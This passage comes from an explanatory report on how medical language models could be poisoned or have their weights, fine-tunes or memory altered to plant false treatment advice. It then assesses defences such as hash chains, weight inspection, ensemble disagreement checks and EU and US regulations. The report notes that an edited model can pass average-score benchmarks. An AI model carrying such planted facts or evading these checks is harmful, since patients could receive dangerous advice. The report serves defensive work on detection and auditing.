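| False | Correct | Correct | The server's memory, file and settings |
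| False | False | Correct | The fine-tuning data and the adapter |
| False | False | False | The original model, or false text in the prompt |

Small numerical differences between machines can change an answer, so the team should repeat the test with several wordings. The case in the last row is the hardest to resolve, because an ordinary mistake by the original model looks the same as one caused by an edit made before the download. In every case, someone must also search past conversations for other patients whose doctors received the same advice.

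### Attack routes and defences

In the table, the altered download and the altered memory each contain one planted fact, and the altered fine-tune was trained on harmful examples. "Tested" means that a defence has had some success in experiments or long practical use, but it may still be unreliable.

| Defence | Altered download | Altered local fine-tune | Altered memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature or file hash | Tested | Ineffective | Ineffective |
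| Audit of training data | Ineffective | Plausible but untested | Ineffective |
| Repeated hashing of memory | Ineffective | Ineffective | Plausible but untested |
| Error-correcting memory | Ineffective | Ineffective | Tested, but only on flipped bits |
| Inspection of the weights | Tested on general facts | Plausible but untested | Plausible but untested |
| Adversarial training | Ineffective | Tested, but only weak attacks | Plausible but untested |
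| Average exam score | Ineffective | Ineffective | Ineffective |
| Question bank on dangerous facts | Plausible but untested | Plausible but untested | Plausible but untested |
| Knowledge-graph check | Plausible but untested | Tested on a similar attack | Plausible but untested |
| A doctor reading the answer | Ineffective alone | Ineffective alone | Ineffective alone |
| Pharmacist's review of prescriptions | Plausible but untested | Plausible but untested | Plausible but untested |

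Adversarial training does not protect against an altered download, because the attacker can edit a copy of the model that never had that training. The table row for the doctor is based on the experiment by Barrit and colleagues. The evidence is weakest for defences against altered memory, since the only successful tests of a defence involved flipped bits.

### Han and colleagues' update control

Han and colleagues propose keeping an unalterable history of changes, using "verification contracts" that block an update until it meets set conditions, and requiring approval from several people with clinical backgrounds. They describe each measure only briefly, so a hospital would have to work out the details.

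A common way to build the history is a hash chain. Each record *r* contains the new model's hash, the reason for the change and the names of those who approved it. The software then computes

cₙ = H(cₙ₋₁, rₙ),

where *H* is a hash function and *cₙ₋₁* is the result for the previous record. If someone rewrites the third record, *c*₃ changes and so does every later value. An administrator with the only copy could recompute the whole chain, so another organisation should keep the latest value. This gives most of the benefit of the "decentralized validation" that Han and colleagues suggest, without a complicated shared system.

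The history is easy to keep because each record takes up less than a page. But a memory edit creates no record, and an accurate record of a malicious fine-tune can look ordinary.

A verification contract can be a simple program that blocks an update until the model passes the automated medical tests. Running 30,000 questions takes less than a day, so most of the cost would probably be staff time. If an ordinary update changes 5% of the answers, reviewing those 1,500 answers at one minute each takes 25 hours, or 75 hours if three clinicians review every change. With three clinicians and four updates a year, that is 300 hours annually. These are rough estimates, and Han and colleagues give no costs.

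Clinicians should approve a list of changed answers, with the reference text beside each one. If they only tried out the model, their approval would add little, because ten clinicians who each asked 100 random questions would probably miss a single altered fact.

Han and colleagues don't specify who would run these tests. A vendor has the staff but would be judging its own product. A single hospital would be more independent, though it may not have 300 hours to spare. It seems most practical for a group of hospitals to share the question bank and the reviewers, with each hospital testing its own server. But more people would then know the questions, so an attacker could obtain them more easily.

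### Recommendations from the JMIR analysis

Abtahi and colleagues' 2026 analysis in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* covers poisoned training data rather than direct parameter edits, but much of their advice applies to both. For attacks through a supplier, they recommend two critical-priority defences: tracking where each model came from and running adversarial tests before deployment. They also warn that developing a model in-house is no protection by itself, because insiders can still reach the training data and hospitals have smaller security teams than large vendors.

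The main technical proposal is to run several models on the same cases and watch for unusual disagreement. The set could include earlier versions of the hospital's model and models from other vendors. If all the current models agree but differ from the older versions, medical practice has probably changed. If one vendor's model differs from all the others, someone should investigate that model.

Abtahi and colleagues report that radiologists disagree on about 3% to 5% of cases even in expert panels, so their system looks for patterns of disagreement instead of raising an alarm at every one. At that rate, 1,000 answers a week would produce 30 to 50 disagreements, and one false answer about a rarely used drug would be hard to find among them. Grouping the disagreements by drug might help. Abtahi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated the system or assessed how much computing it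 needs.

Another suggested defence is to build fixed medical rules into AI systems, for example to flag contraindicated drug combinations. Such a rule should catch a recommendation to take ibuprofen with warfarin, whatever caused the model to write it, but it works only for dangers that someone has already written down.

Finally, they recommend regular training for clinicians, data scientists, IT staff and managers, including simulated attacks by a security team. In one of these exercises, the hospital could plant a false fact in a test copy of its model and see which stage detects it. The results would also be useful to other hospitals, because many cells in the table are untested.

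### How privacy rules can hinder an audit

Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy law makes poisoning harder to find, because investigators may have to compare records from many patients or several hospitals. The US health privacy law, HIPAA, allows such comparisons for hospital operations or research under certain conditions, such as removing identifying details. Most institutions still avoid large-scale searches of identifiable records because they fear breaking the rules. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also allows some processing for security, but the hospital must document its legal grounds. Abtahi and colleagues call these problems "substantive operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers".

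One estimate is that poisoning typically takes 6 to 12 months to detect, and longer where privacy rules limit monitoring. This is expert judgement, since no real incidents were available to measure.

Privacy rules should hinder the search for a weight edit much less than the review of real conversations, because hashes, weight inspection and question banks need no patient data. The hospital may need to review conversations when it samples them for routine checks, or when it looks for other affected patients after an incident. Agreeing the legal grounds and access rules for these reviews before the model goes into use would save time.

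### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a legal duty to check for altered weights. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their outputs or performance. Where appropriate, they must also have measures to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data or of pre-trained components used in training.

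An altered download that the hospital then fine-tunes fits this description well. Altered memory seems to fall only under the general duty, and an engineer who misuses legitimate access might not count as an "unauthorised third party". The article doesn't require a hash check, a weight inspection or any other specific test.

There is no settled way to measure compliance with Article 15 of the EU AI Act either. One of its paragraphs requires the Commission to encourage methods for measuring accuracy and robustness, but doesn't mention cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) aims to inform those methods and the technical standards meant to accompany the law.

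Delays to the standards are one reason that Article 15 does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems to two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include emergency patient triage.
- 2 August 2028 for AI covered by EU product safety law, a group in which the National Law Review includes medical devices.

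A model that recommends treatments would probably fall under the later date. The rules apply to a high-risk system already in use by its date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, which could affect some public hospitals. The Commission can also limit particular requirements for devices if product law already gives equal protection.

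These duties fall mainly on the provider, the organisation that develops the system. A hospital that builds an assistant from an open model and puts it into service under its own name could itself be the provider.

### What US rules require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates only some health care AI as medical devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). A hospital's documentation assistant may therefore fall outside the FDA's rules.

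For software that counts as a medical device, the main document is the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (3 February 2026). Its security controls include a category for the integrity of code, data and execution, which could reasonably cover a model's weights file. However, the guidance isn't binding, and the FDA uses "should" in it to mean "recommended".

The binding rules in section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act require makers of certain devices that can connect to the internet to plan how to handle security flaws, maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of cybersecurity, and list their software components. The FDA could use the requirement for cybersecurity processes to ask how a manufacturer protects its model's weights, but none of these rules specifies a test for altered weights.

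Other FDA documents deal with AI more directly. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes how a manufacturer can get planned changes to an AI-enabled device authorised in advance. Such a plan could include the tests that Han and colleagues want before each update. The FDA also published draft guidance in January 2025 on managing AI-enabled devices throughout their life cycle. According to MedTech Dive, in April 2026 the agency still planned to issue a final version.

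In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which sets no requirements. According to the National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), it raises the possibility of monitoring the underlying foundation model as well as the manufacturer's own version. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a proposal to assess these devices somewhat like trainee doctors, first on benchmarks of knowledge and safety, then on evidence from clinical or similar conditions. An edited model could pass the benchmarks if they measured only its average performance.

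None of these EU or US texts requires a test for altered weights. Abtahi and colleagues want regulators to require adversarial testing before a device goes on sale, and to issue guidance on continuous monitoring and reporting suspected attacks. For now, a hospital that buys a model would have to put such a test in its contract. The contract should also give the hospital the right to inspect the weights after an incident, because Abtahi and colleagues warn that legal and contractual barriers prevent thorough investigation of proprietary models.
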